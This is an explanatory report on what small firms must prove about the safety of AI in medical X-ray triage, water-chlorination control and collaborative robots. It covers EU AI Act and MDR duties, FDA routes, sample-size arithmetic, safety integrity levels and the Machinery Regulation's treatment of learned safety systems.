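# How small firms can show that their AI is safe in medical devices, industrial control and robotics

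## What must a small firm show before its AI is used where failure can injure people?

A company that sells AI for hospitals, water works or factories has to show that the product is safe enough for its use before anyone relies on it. Engineers and regulators use the term "assurance" for producing this evidence and having someone check it. In the European Union, much of this work is a legal duty. Sector laws on medical devices and machinery have long required it, and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI (Regulation 2024/1689, in force since August 2024), adds requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. A large manufacturer may have its own test laboratory, a regulatory department and a red team, which deliberately tries to make a system fail or misbehave. A start-up with none of these must answer much the same questions about the same hazards.

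This section uses three invented firms as examples. The first has 12 staff and makes software that reads chest X-rays and moves the urgent ones to the top of a radiologist's queue. The second has 20 staff and makes an AI controller that sets the chlorine dose at a drinking-water works. The third has 30 staff and makes a robot arm that works without a fence and stops when a learned vision system (one trained on example images instead of programmed rule by rule) detects a person. Each product can hurt people through an ordinary mistake. The software could leave an X-ray showing a collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue. The controller could add too little chlorine to kill the bacteria, or too much. The vision system could miss a crouching worker, and the arm would keep moving.

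EU law defines a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) as a firm with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Within that class, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, and a micro enterprise has fewer than 10 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. All three invented firms are small, provided that their finances stay under the limit and no bigger company owns them, because an owner's staff and turnover also count toward the limits. A firm's size affects its fees and paperwork but does not lower the level of protection its product must reach.

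Headcount is a poor guide to how many people a product can injure, since twenty people can write the controller that doses an entire town's water. That is a better reason to care about small firms in these sectors than how common they are. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, most companies in the Union are SMEs and most of those are micro or small, but this is a fact about the whole economy, not these sectors in particular.

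### Testing a system, running a firm, and the outside check

Suppose the invented X-ray firm tests its software on 2,000 old X-rays with known diagnoses, and the software flags 95 of the 100 collapsed lungs among them. A red team would add a harsher test, using rotated images, images from an old scanner, or images with a pacemaker in the way.

The 95 is believable only if none of the test images were also in the training data, the version on sale is the one that was tested, and nobody ran the test five times and kept the best score. Checking this takes records, because the software alone can't show it. A firm produces those records through a quality management system (QMS), meaning its documented procedures for design, testing, change control and follow-up after sale.

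A hospital that buys the software can rarely inspect the test or the records, so the law provides for a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Often a notified body does the assessment. This is an organisation, usually private, that an EU state has designated for the job. The invented X-ray firm needs a notified body, but the invented water firm can do its own assessment under the AI Act, because among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently call for notified bodies.

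People often confuse these things. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is evidence that the invented robot firm has procedures, but not that its vision system can see a crouching worker. Conversely, a firm may have an excellent test score, but without version control nobody can tell which version of its software the score applies to. An outsider's approval is evidence only about what the outsider examined.

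### Two routes to "high-risk"

The AI Act's main safety requirements apply to a high-risk AI system, and Article 6 offers two ways of becoming one.

One route covers AI that is a product under one of the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, but only if that law also requires an assessment by an outside body. Annex I includes medical device law, which requires a notified body to assess software that informs diagnosis, so this route covers the invented X-ray firm's software. Machinery law requires an outside assessment for certain machine-learning safety components, probably including the invented robot firm's person detector.

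A system can also be high-risk because of its use, whatever product it is part of. Annex III lists these uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The invented water firm's controller is covered if it is a safety component.

Since July 2026, a safety component has been a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. A firm can't avoid the law just by marketing its controller as a way to save chemicals. Article 6 now excludes AI whose only job is a non-safety one, such as performance optimisation or convenience, and the preamble to the amendment leaves it to the maker to determine the intended purpose. But under another new paragraph, AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

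So the argument depends on the plant. If an independent chlorine analyser with a fixed limit shuts off the dosing pump when the controller goes wrong, an engineer could argue that the failure endangers nobody. Relying on this would be risky for the firm, since it does not decide how each water works sets its alarms. The Commission was also slow to provide guidance, and its guidelines on classification were still a draft in June, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

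### The seven requirements

Articles 9 to 15 set out what a high-risk system and its maker must achieve.

- Article 9, risk management: the maker works out what can go wrong over the system's whole life, reduces those risks, and tests the system against measures fixed beforehand.
- Article 10, data: the data for training and testing must be relevant, representative of the people and places the system will meet, and as free of errors as possible, and the maker must look for bias in them.
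- Article 11, technical documentation: before sale the maker writes a file from which an authority or notified body can judge the system, and then keeps it current.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system logs events automatically as it runs, so that someone can trace a failure afterwards.
- Article 13, transparency: the maker gives the buyer instructions that explain what the system is for, how accurate it is and when it is likely to fail.
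- Article 14, human oversight: the design lets a person understand the output, overrule it and stop the system.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system reaches a level of each that is appropriate to its purpose, and holds that level throughout its life.

None of the seven requirements sets a numerical threshold. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't define it, so the maker has to choose a figure, such as detecting 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs, and defend it. The same requirement can also call for very different engineering. A radiologist has minutes to overrule the invented X-ray firm's software, but a worker in the path of the invented robot firm's arm has a fraction of a second, so oversight of the robot cannot mean a person watching a screen.

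Unlike the other items on the list, Article 17 concerns the firm, and requires every maker of a high-risk system to have a quality management system (QMS). A small maker may scale its procedures to its size, but the European Union's amendment still requires the same rigour and level of protection.

These requirements will apply to the invented robot firm indirectly. The amendment moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, so the Act's requirements no longer bind its makers directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, covering the seven above as well as quality management, record-keeping through logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The Commission has not yet settled the wording, so the firm knows broadly what its duties will be but not exactly how they will be written.

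### The calendar

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. Parliament and Council postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. Summaries of it are unreliable on dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May. Arthur Cox's briefing describes an extension of up to two years. The regulation actually delayed the requirements by sixteen months for listed uses, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for regulated products, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The dates below come from the Official Journal.

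| Date | What happens | Invented firm most affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines are due on fitting AI Act duties into existing product-safety procedures | X-ray |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission is due to specify where product law already protects people well enough to limit AI Act duties | X-ray |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements apply to listed uses (Annex III) | Water |
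| 2 August 2028 | Requirements apply to regulated products (Annex I); the matching machinery requirements apply by the same day | X-ray and robot |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if unchanged | Water, where the operator is a public authority |

The postponement does not change existing sector law. The hypothetical X-ray firm cannot sell its product today without meeting the medical device rules, and the robot firm must already comply with machinery law.

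The law also has a grace period. A firm that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the applicable date can keep selling the same type and model without new certification until it significantly changes the design. This works better for products whose design rarely changes, such as pumps, than for software. A firm that retrains its model every few months on data from new hospitals or scanners would have to argue each time that the change was not significant. It could also keep the exemption by not improving the product, so a law meant to protect safety could discourage improvements.

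### One standard out, the rest in draft

The seven requirements contain no numbers, so firms look to technical standards for detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission cites in the Official Journal in support of a law. Using one is voluntary, but authorities presume that a product which follows it meets the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards organisations, reviews the result, and then decides whether to cite it, as it explained in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

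Standards for the AI Act have been delayed. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The organisations missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025. The amending regulation gives the delay as one reason for postponing the Act's requirements.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, there is no formal vote. Comments from the enquiry are held for the next version, and work on that version begins immediately after publication. Firms get the standard sooner, but the committee already expects to revise it.

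EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only harmonised standard for the Act so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard in support of the Act. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. Accounts that date the standard itself to October are giving the date of that citation. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) notes that it supports Article 17, so it covers how a firm is run. There is no harmonised standard yet for Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the AI system itself.

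No second standard appears to have followed by early December. In October the Parliament's briefing listed the rest as still in development, and the European standard published on 18 November supports a different law, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed drafts in July on risk management, datasets, bias, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, and a method for evaluating computer vision that would interest both the X-ray firm and the robot firm. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on how openly such standards are developed. The inquiry had also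 asked how inclusive the process is, which matters to a firm of 12 that cannot spare an engineer for committee work.

In the meantime a small firm can read the drafts, but following one gives it no presumption of conformity. It has to argue directly from the text of the Act and persuade whoever checks its file that its own test plan and thresholds are good enough, work for which a large company has dedicated staff.

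The wait for a risk-management standard could last almost until the deadline. The draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, about fifteen months after its due date, and the catalogue entry in iTeh's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the standard's publication date. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. At that pace, the risk-management standard would have legal effect around the end of June 2027, five months before the invented water firm's requirements start to apply.

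## What must the maker of an AI medical device prove, and to whom?

The hypothetical X-ray firm cannot wait for the missing AI standards, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR, Regulation 2017/745) already applies to its software. Before selling in the EU, the firm must convince a notified body that the software does what the firm claims and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The AI Act will add duties from August 2028, unless the EU first removes medical devices from the Act's direct scope, as the Commission has proposed. In the United States, the firm must convince a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

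### The EU route, step by step

The guidance MDCG 2025-6 explains how the MDR and the AI Act fit together. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), where national device authorities meet, published it in June 2025 with the AI Board, which brings together the member states' AI authorities. Under the guidance, a maker can handle both laws with one quality management system, one technical file and one assessment. The dates it gives are outdated because it was published before the postponement.

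The firm starts by writing down the device's intended purpose. For the invented X-ray firm, this could be to move chest X-rays of adults with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of a radiologist's reading list. Sales material counts toward the intended purpose as much as the instructions do, so if the firm's website promises to "diagnose" collapsed lungs, the firm must prove that the device can diagnose them. Both laws also require the firm to plan for foreseeable misuse. For example, a hospital might assume that unflagged X-rays are clear and leave them until morning.

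A device's intended purpose determines which of the MDR's four risk classes it falls into, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A collapsed lung can kill, so a literal reading puts the invented X-ray firm's software in class III. But the MDCG's guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, also considers how much the output influences decisions about care. It puts software that diagnoses a critical condition in class III, and software that helps to steer care, including by triage, in IIb. The firm would probably argue for IIb, and its notified body would have to agree.

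A device's class determines whether the AI Act's main requirements apply, though the Act does not change the class. The requirements do not apply to Class I software, which the maker certifies on its own. This gives firms a reason to make modest claims about what their products do.

The firm must then show three things in a clinical evaluation. First, there must be an accepted link between what the software looks for and the condition, which is already in textbooks for a collapsed lung. Second, the software must find the sign reliably, which the firm can test on stored X-rays. Third, using the software must benefit patients, which here means that radiologists reach collapsed lungs sooner. Tests on stored X-rays are weak evidence of this benefit, because no radiologist is working through a queue. The MDR generally requires a clinical investigation (a study on patients) only for implants and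 class III devices. The maker of a class IIb device can therefore argue that stored images and published studies are enough, though its notified body may disagree. The AI Act also requires the firm to document where its training and test images came from, who labelled them and which patients are missing from them.

The firm also manages risk throughout this work. It lists the hazards, reduces them by design where it can, and uses warnings only for what remains. One easily overlooked hazard of triage is that moving one X-ray up the queue moves others down, so every false alarm delays other patients. A maximum waiting time for every X-ray would limit the delay. The AI Act extends risk management to fundamental rights, such as a patient's right not to get worse care because of sex or ethnic origin. It also covers attacks specific to machine learning, such as tampering with the training data.

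All this evidence goes into the technical documentation. The MDR requires a description of the device, the test results, the risk file and the clinical evaluation. The AI Act also requires the training method, the main design choices, the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, and any changes the firm has planned.

The notified body then audits the quality management system. Auditors visit the firm, interview staff and might follow one software change from the first bug report to the release. The AI Act requires the system to include procedures for managing data as well. The MDR also requires a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance, but a firm with fewer than 50 staff doesn't have to employ one if it has an outside expert permanently available.

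If the file and the audit satisfy the notified body, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The firm then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on its product. Under the AI Act, the same body will also check the AI requirements during this assessment, with stronger powers than it has now. It will be able to examine the training and test data, demand further tests or run its own, and, as a last resort to settle a doubt, inspect the trained model.

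The firm's duties continue after certification. A class IIb maker must write a safety report every year and be audited at least once a year. It must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody died. Since late May 2026, makers have had to use EUDAMED, the EU's device database, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. The AI Act also requires the firm to keep automatic logs for at least six months and to have a plan for monitoring how the system performs in use. The firm reports incidents that injure patients under the MDR and does not have to report them again under the AI Act.

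These rules are harder to apply to retraining. The MDR requires the notified body to approve substantial changes to a certified device. Under the AI Act, a change does not require a new assessment if the firm described it in advance and the notified body covered it in the original assessment. The invented X-ray firm might describe in its original file how it will retrain its model on images from new scanners, but it would still have to show that the update needs no new approval under the MDR.

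### How many X-rays would show 90% sensitivity?

Neither law sets a sample size, so the firm has to choose one and defend it. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the software catches, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose the invented X-ray firm expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives the number of X-rays that must show a collapsed lung:

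n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and d = 0.05, the result is 138.3, so the firm needs 139 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. X-rays without one don't count towards this estimate. If the firm also claims 90% specificity with the same margin, it needs another 139 without a collapsed lung. Narrowing the margin to 3 points raises the requirement to 385 of each.

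An estimate of 90%, give or take 5 points, does not show that sensitivity is at least 90%. In the earlier invented test, the software flagged 95 of 100 collapsed lungs. That result falls just short of showing at least 90%, because the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If the true figure is 95%, the firm needs about 240 positive X-rays for an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeds 90%.

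An overall figure can hide a weak spot. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues showed this in a 2021 paper in *Nature Medicine*. Their chest X-ray models wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy more often when the patients were women, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. To rule out such gaps, the firm needs enough positive X-rays in each group:

| What must hold to within 5 points | Groups | Positive X-rays | Negative X-rays |
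|---|---|---|---|
| The overall result | 1 | 139 | 139 |
| The result in each of 4 hospitals | 4 | 556 | 556 |
| Each combination of hospital and 3 scanner types | 12 | 1,668 | 1,668 |
| Each combination that also includes 4 patient groups | 48 | 6,672 | 6,672 |

Positive cases take the longest to collect. If 2% of a hospital's chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, the firm would have to go through about 6,950 consecutive X-rays to find 139 positives, and about 334,000 to find enough for the last row. Picking known cases from an archive is much quicker, but archives may hold mostly obvious cases, which make the software look better than it is.

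A small firm can reduce the number of positive cases it needs in two ways. It can report results separately by hospital, by scanner type and by patient group, instead of for every combination. If the positives are spread evenly, 556 are enough for all three breakdowns, but they rarely are. If one scanner type supplies only a tenth of the positives, the firm needs 1,390 to get 139 from that scanner. The firm can also accept a margin of error of 10 percentage points within groups, which takes about 35 positives per group, although the formula is only approximate at such small numbers. With 48 groups, two or three of the 95% intervals can be expected to miss the true value by chance, so one bad result doesn't prove a defect, though it is a reason to collect more data.

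Specificity matters just as much for a triage product. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung and the product correctly flags about 18 of them, at 90% specificity it would also flag 98 X-rays without one. About five out of six flagged X-rays would be false alarms, and radiologists might stop treating flags as urgent.

### The United States and Britain

In the US, most AI medical devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If a device with low to moderate risk has no predicate, the maker can use the De Novo route, and the device can then serve as a predicate for others. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request from the start-up Viz.ai for software that alerts specialists to possible strokes on brain scans. This created a category for triage software, under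 which the FDA cleared products for collapsed lungs in 2019. The invented X-ray firm could therefore use the 510(k) route.

To stay in that category, the software must not mark a location on the image or remove cases from the queue. If the firm adds an outline around the suspected collapse, the software leaves the category and the firm needs different evidence. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the quality standard that medical device makers use in the EU, so the paperwork overlaps with Europe's more than it used to.

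The US has more settled rules on retraining than the EU. Under a 2022 law, a maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their effect on benefits and risks. The invented X-ray firm could propose to retrain on images from new scanners, test every version on a fixed set of X-rays never used for training, and release an update only if sensitivity stays above a stated limit. Once the FDA authorises the plan, updates that follow it need no new 510(k).

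The FDA charges a small business a quarter of the standard fee. To qualify, a firm and its affiliates must have annual sales of no more than $100 million. In the fee year that ended in September 2026, a small business paid $6,517 instead of $26,067 for a 510(k), and about $43,400 instead of $173,782 for a De Novo request. The amounts change every October. For device types on a published list, the maker can instead pay an accredited outside reviewer to do the first review of a 510(k), and then owes the FDA no application fee. Unlike a notified body, the reviewer only makes a recommendation. The FDA makes the decision, and aims to do so within 30 days of receiving the recommendation.

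Britain's regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and the country's device rules date from 2002. A maker can obtain a British mark, which requires a check by an approved body for anything above class I, or rely on its EU certificate under the MDR until at least June 2030. The invented X-ray firm would therefore probably get its EU certificate first, register the software with the MHRA and, if based abroad, appoint a UK representative. The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the MDR. The MHRA also runs a regulatory sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock.

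### Recalls of AI devices

The 510(k) route usually requires no prospective study on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, August 2025) matched the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024 with the agency's recall records. Sixty devices, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

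The researchers also found no reported clinical validation, meaning a test of the device on real patients or their data, for 78% of the recalls at large, established public companies, 97% at smaller public companies and 40% at private companies. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls and nearly 99% of the recalled units.

The study does not show that private start-ups make safer devices. Public companies sell far more units, so more users can notice a fault, and a private company is not necessarily small. The 40% figure is also based on few cases, since private companies had fewer than 19 recalls. The link between validation and fewer recalls does not prove that testing prevents them, because firms that test carefully may be careful in other ways too. The early timing of the recalls is more informative, because if many faults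 emerge within a year of ordinary use, a good trial before sale would probably have caught some of them.

### Should the AI Act still apply directly to medical devices?

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law, COM(2025) 1023, for reasons that particularly concern small firms. SMEs make up around 90% of Europe's more than 38,000 medical technology companies, according to the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The Commission's evaluation found that the MDR had made devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. The proposal would also move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I so that, as with machinery, any AI requirements would have to come through the sector's own law.

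The 2026 amendment of the AI Act, often called the Omnibus, exempted machinery from the high-risk requirements but not medical devices, although some commentaries state that it exempted medical devices too. When negotiators reached their deal on 7 May, *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the industry association MedTech Europe, confirmed that medical technologies would stay under those requirements and complained that industrial AI had won an exemption under German pressure. The legal commentary *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, published in Mondaq, describes a full exemption for machinery and only a more limited mechanism for medical devices. Under that mechanism, the Commission must identify overlaps between the AI Act and medical device law by August 2027.

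Manufacturers argue that they should not have to prove the same thing under both the MDR and the AI Act. *Position paper AI Omnibus and MDR revision*, from the German medical technology association BVMed, points out that the MDR already requires safety evidence, assessment by notified bodies and monitoring after sale, and asks for any AI requirements to be added to it. The opposing argument is that the MDR contains no AI requirements yet. *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits*, published by TÜV AI.Lab in March 2026, reported that 11 of 12 EU product laws had no AI-specific requirements and that the twelfth, on machinery, covered only some aspects. It concluded that removing these sectors from the AI Act would amount to deregulation.

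Both sides have money at stake. Manufacturers pay for the tests, and TÜV AI.Lab belongs to Germany's TÜV companies, which make their money from testing and certification. Their association, the TÜV-Verband, has registered its lobbying on the MDR with the German parliament, and its *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026) lists independent third-party testing among the things the association wants to protect. The German social insurers, who sell neither devices nor certificates, warn in their joint statement, DSV (2026), that the wider reform changes more than three quarters of the MDR's articles and could affect patient safety.

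TÜV AI.Lab is right about the text of the law. The MDR requires software to be reliable and developed according to the state of the art, but it has no specific rules on training data, bias or logging. The gap is narrower in practice because notified bodies already ask makers about training data, using a questionnaire that their associations published in 2024. Without the AI Act, a maker that objects to one of those questions could more easily argue that the law does not require an answer. Complying with both laws is also less of a burden than manufacturers suggest, since one file and one assessment can serve both. But the notified body needs competence in AI, and most of the standards are missing.

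The reform has moved quickly this autumn. In September the TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* warned that medical devices might leave the AI Act with little notice while attention was on the larger reform. The Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband said the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the committee accepted the move.

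Governments were less united at first. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several countries supported limiting the AI Act for medical devices. Some also wanted stronger powers to set AI requirements within device law. Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026), a Cypriot news report, says that health ministers agreed on a negotiating position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, published the same day, objects that the position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker AI safety requirements. It proposes instead that makers with a proven record of quality and safety get lighter, cheaper assessments, while everyone else keeps the current ones.

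In June the Council expected the full Parliament to vote in early 2027, after which the two institutions must agree on a common text. They may not finish before the AI Act's requirements start to apply to medical devices on 2 August 2028, so the hypothetical X-ray firm cannot know which version of the rules it will face. It can still record the hospital, scanner type and patient group for every image it collects, because both the notified body and the FDA have reason to ask for results by group, and those details are hard to recover later.

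## What must makers of AI for industrial control and robots prove, and to whom?

Makers of machines and process plants argue that their products are safe mostly from failure rates, whereas medical device makers rely mostly on patient data. Machine and plant makers were doing this long before they used AI, through a discipline called functional safety, which makes safety functions such as emergency stops work with a stated reliability. The invented robot firm and the invented water firm both have to fit a learned system into this discipline. The robot firm may then need a notified body's approval, but the water firm probably won't need anyone's approval, even though its product could harm far more people.

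### Safety functions and integrity levels

A safety function is something a system does to prevent a particular harm, such as stopping a robot arm before it reaches a person or a dosing pump when chlorine passes a limit. The general standard for such functions is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Engineers who follow it estimate how often the harm would happen without the function and decide how much rarer it has to become. They then give the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level allows a range of failure probabilities, measured differently depending on how often the function has to act.

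| Level | Acts at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Acts more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

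The invented robot firm's arm may have to stop for people many times a day, so the hourly figures apply to it. Robot makers often use a related scale, the performance levels a to e in the standard ISO 13849. Level d covers the same hourly range as SIL 2.

These probabilities describe random hardware failures. Software fails in the same way every time the same conditions arise, so IEC 61508 sets rules for how people develop it. Developers write a specification, trace each piece of code back to it, review the code, and check that the tests exercise every branch. The process is stricter at higher levels.

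### Why a learned detector fits badly

That process assumes that somebody can write down what the software should do. The invented robot firm trained a model because nobody can fully specify what a person looks like to a camera. No engineer can trace any of the model's millions of numerical weights to a line in a specification. Testing every branch of the code proves little, because nearly the same code runs for every image. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also predates the current wave of machine learning, and its software tables advise against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

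A model can dangerously mistake a crouching worker for a crate even when the camera and processor work perfectly. A failure rate calculated for the hardware does not include such errors.

The firm would struggle to show this reliability by testing alone. To be 95% confident that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours, it would need about three million hours of operation without one. Running day and night, that would take one robot 342 years, or a hundred robots almost three and a half years. If the firm retrained the model, it would have to start the count again. Time at a shared manufacturing test site would help the firm find weaknesses, but it couldn't provide three million hours.

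ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the safety function. The robot firm's detector is as close as possible, since it makes the safety decision itself. Other AI systems sit outside the safety function but still affect it, for example by making it act more often, and some are separated well enough to have no effect. The report also sorts the technology by whether engineers can assess it with existing standards, with existing standards plus extra measures, or not at all. A neural network that detects people probably belongs in the middle group. The extra measures include checks on the data, a defined range of operating conditions, redundancy, and supervision by a component that doesn't use machine learning.

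A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have since been developing a technical specification from it, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and worked examples. A small robot maker should follow this specification most closely, though complying with it would not by itself give a presumption of conformity under EU law.

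### A conventional guard around the AI

The usual design lets the AI optimise the process but includes a simple, conventional system that can override it. At a water works, the AI could choose the chlorine dose while an independent analyser, wired to a relay, stops the pump if chlorine passes a fixed limit.

Engineers can calculate what such a trip contributes. Suppose it has a dangerous hidden fault about once in a million hours, and the works tests it once a year (8,760 hours). A fault that arises at a random moment stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the trip is broken when needed is roughly:

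failure rate × test interval / 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044

This falls in the SIL 2 range, although the full standard also sets conditions on the trip's structure and development. If the AI orders a dangerous overdose once a year, the trip lets through 0.0044 overdoses a year, or one in about 228 years. If the plant tests the trip only every three years, one overdose gets through in 76 years, and the trip drops to the SIL 1 range.

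The calculation changes a great deal if the two systems aren't independent. Suppose that 5% of the AI's dangerous errors come from a faulty chlorine sensor, and that the trip relies on the same sensor. The trip would miss those errors, so overdoses would occur about once in 18 years, and a better relay would barely reduce that rate. For a small firm on a tight budget, a second sensor is a much better purchase than a more reliable trip.

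The trip also makes it possible to prove the claim about the AI itself, because the firm now has to show no more than one dangerous error a year instead of one in a million hours. Three plant-years without an error would support that limit with 95% confidence. The firm can study every activation of the trip as a recorded near miss.

But stopping the pump only protects against too much chlorine. If the AI doses too little, stopping the pump makes things worse, so the works also needs a low limit that triggers a fixed backup dose or stops the water from leaving. A robot is easier, because a stopped arm is nearly always safer than a moving one. The invented robot firm could add a certified laser scanner that stops the arm whenever anything crosses a boundary on the floor, and use its learned vision only to slow the arm earlier and more smoothly. But the scanner can't tell a worker from a trolley,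 so the arm would stop more often. That would make it harder to sell, because customers were paying for an arm that could tell the difference.

### The robot firm and "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. About 98% of machinery companies are SMEs, according to the preamble to the adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023).

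The regulation lists its essential health and safety requirements in its own Annex III, not the AI Act's. Several apply directly to a learned safety system. The invented robot firm must show that its arm stays within its defined task and movement space, that a fault in the control system doesn't create a hazard, and that protective devices either remain fully effective or stop the machine. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings in a way that could become dangerous, including while the machine is learning. The robot must also record data on its safety decisions, which the firm or its customer keeps for a year, and keep a log of each version of the safety software for five years.

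Annex I determines who checks all this. Part A includes systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and these always need a notified body. The body can examine the design and a sample product, audit the firm's quality system, or inspect each unit. Examining the design probably suits a small firm with one model of arm best. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limits the body's assessment to the learned system when that system is embedded in a machine, leaving the rest of the robot to the maker.

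The invented robot firm trains its detector, freezes the weights and then sells the arm. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether a frozen model has it. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that few machine-learning systems go on learning once in use. It still favours a reading based on capability, under which the timing of the learning isn't decisive. Intertek sells testing, so this reading would bring it more customers.

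Some of the regulation's wording supports the opposite view. It requires makers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifecycle, which describes changes after sale that a frozen detector doesn't undergo.

The purpose of Part A favours including frozen models. The regulation places a category there if it is seriously dangerous and meets a further condition, such as lacking harmonised standards or having uncertain methods of risk assessment. A frozen person detector meets both of these conditions. Excluding frozen models would also leave the category nearly empty, because a detector that rewrote its own rules on the factory floor would struggle to satisfy the ban on dangerous self-modification. The case for inclusion seems stronger, so a small firm should plan for a notified body, although a court could reasonably decide otherwise.

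The choice of reading matters a lot, partly because Part B of the same annex separately lists "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". A maker may do its own assessment of a Part B product if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, but no such standards exist yet for a learned detector. The regulation also defines safety components as products sold independently, so the Part B entry arguably doesn't cover a detector that the firm only builds into its own arm.

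| Does "self-evolving" include frozen models? | How the robot firm sells its detector | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Separately or inside its own arm | A notified body |
| No | Separately | A notified body, until harmonised standards cover it |
| No | Inside its own arm | Probably the firm alone |

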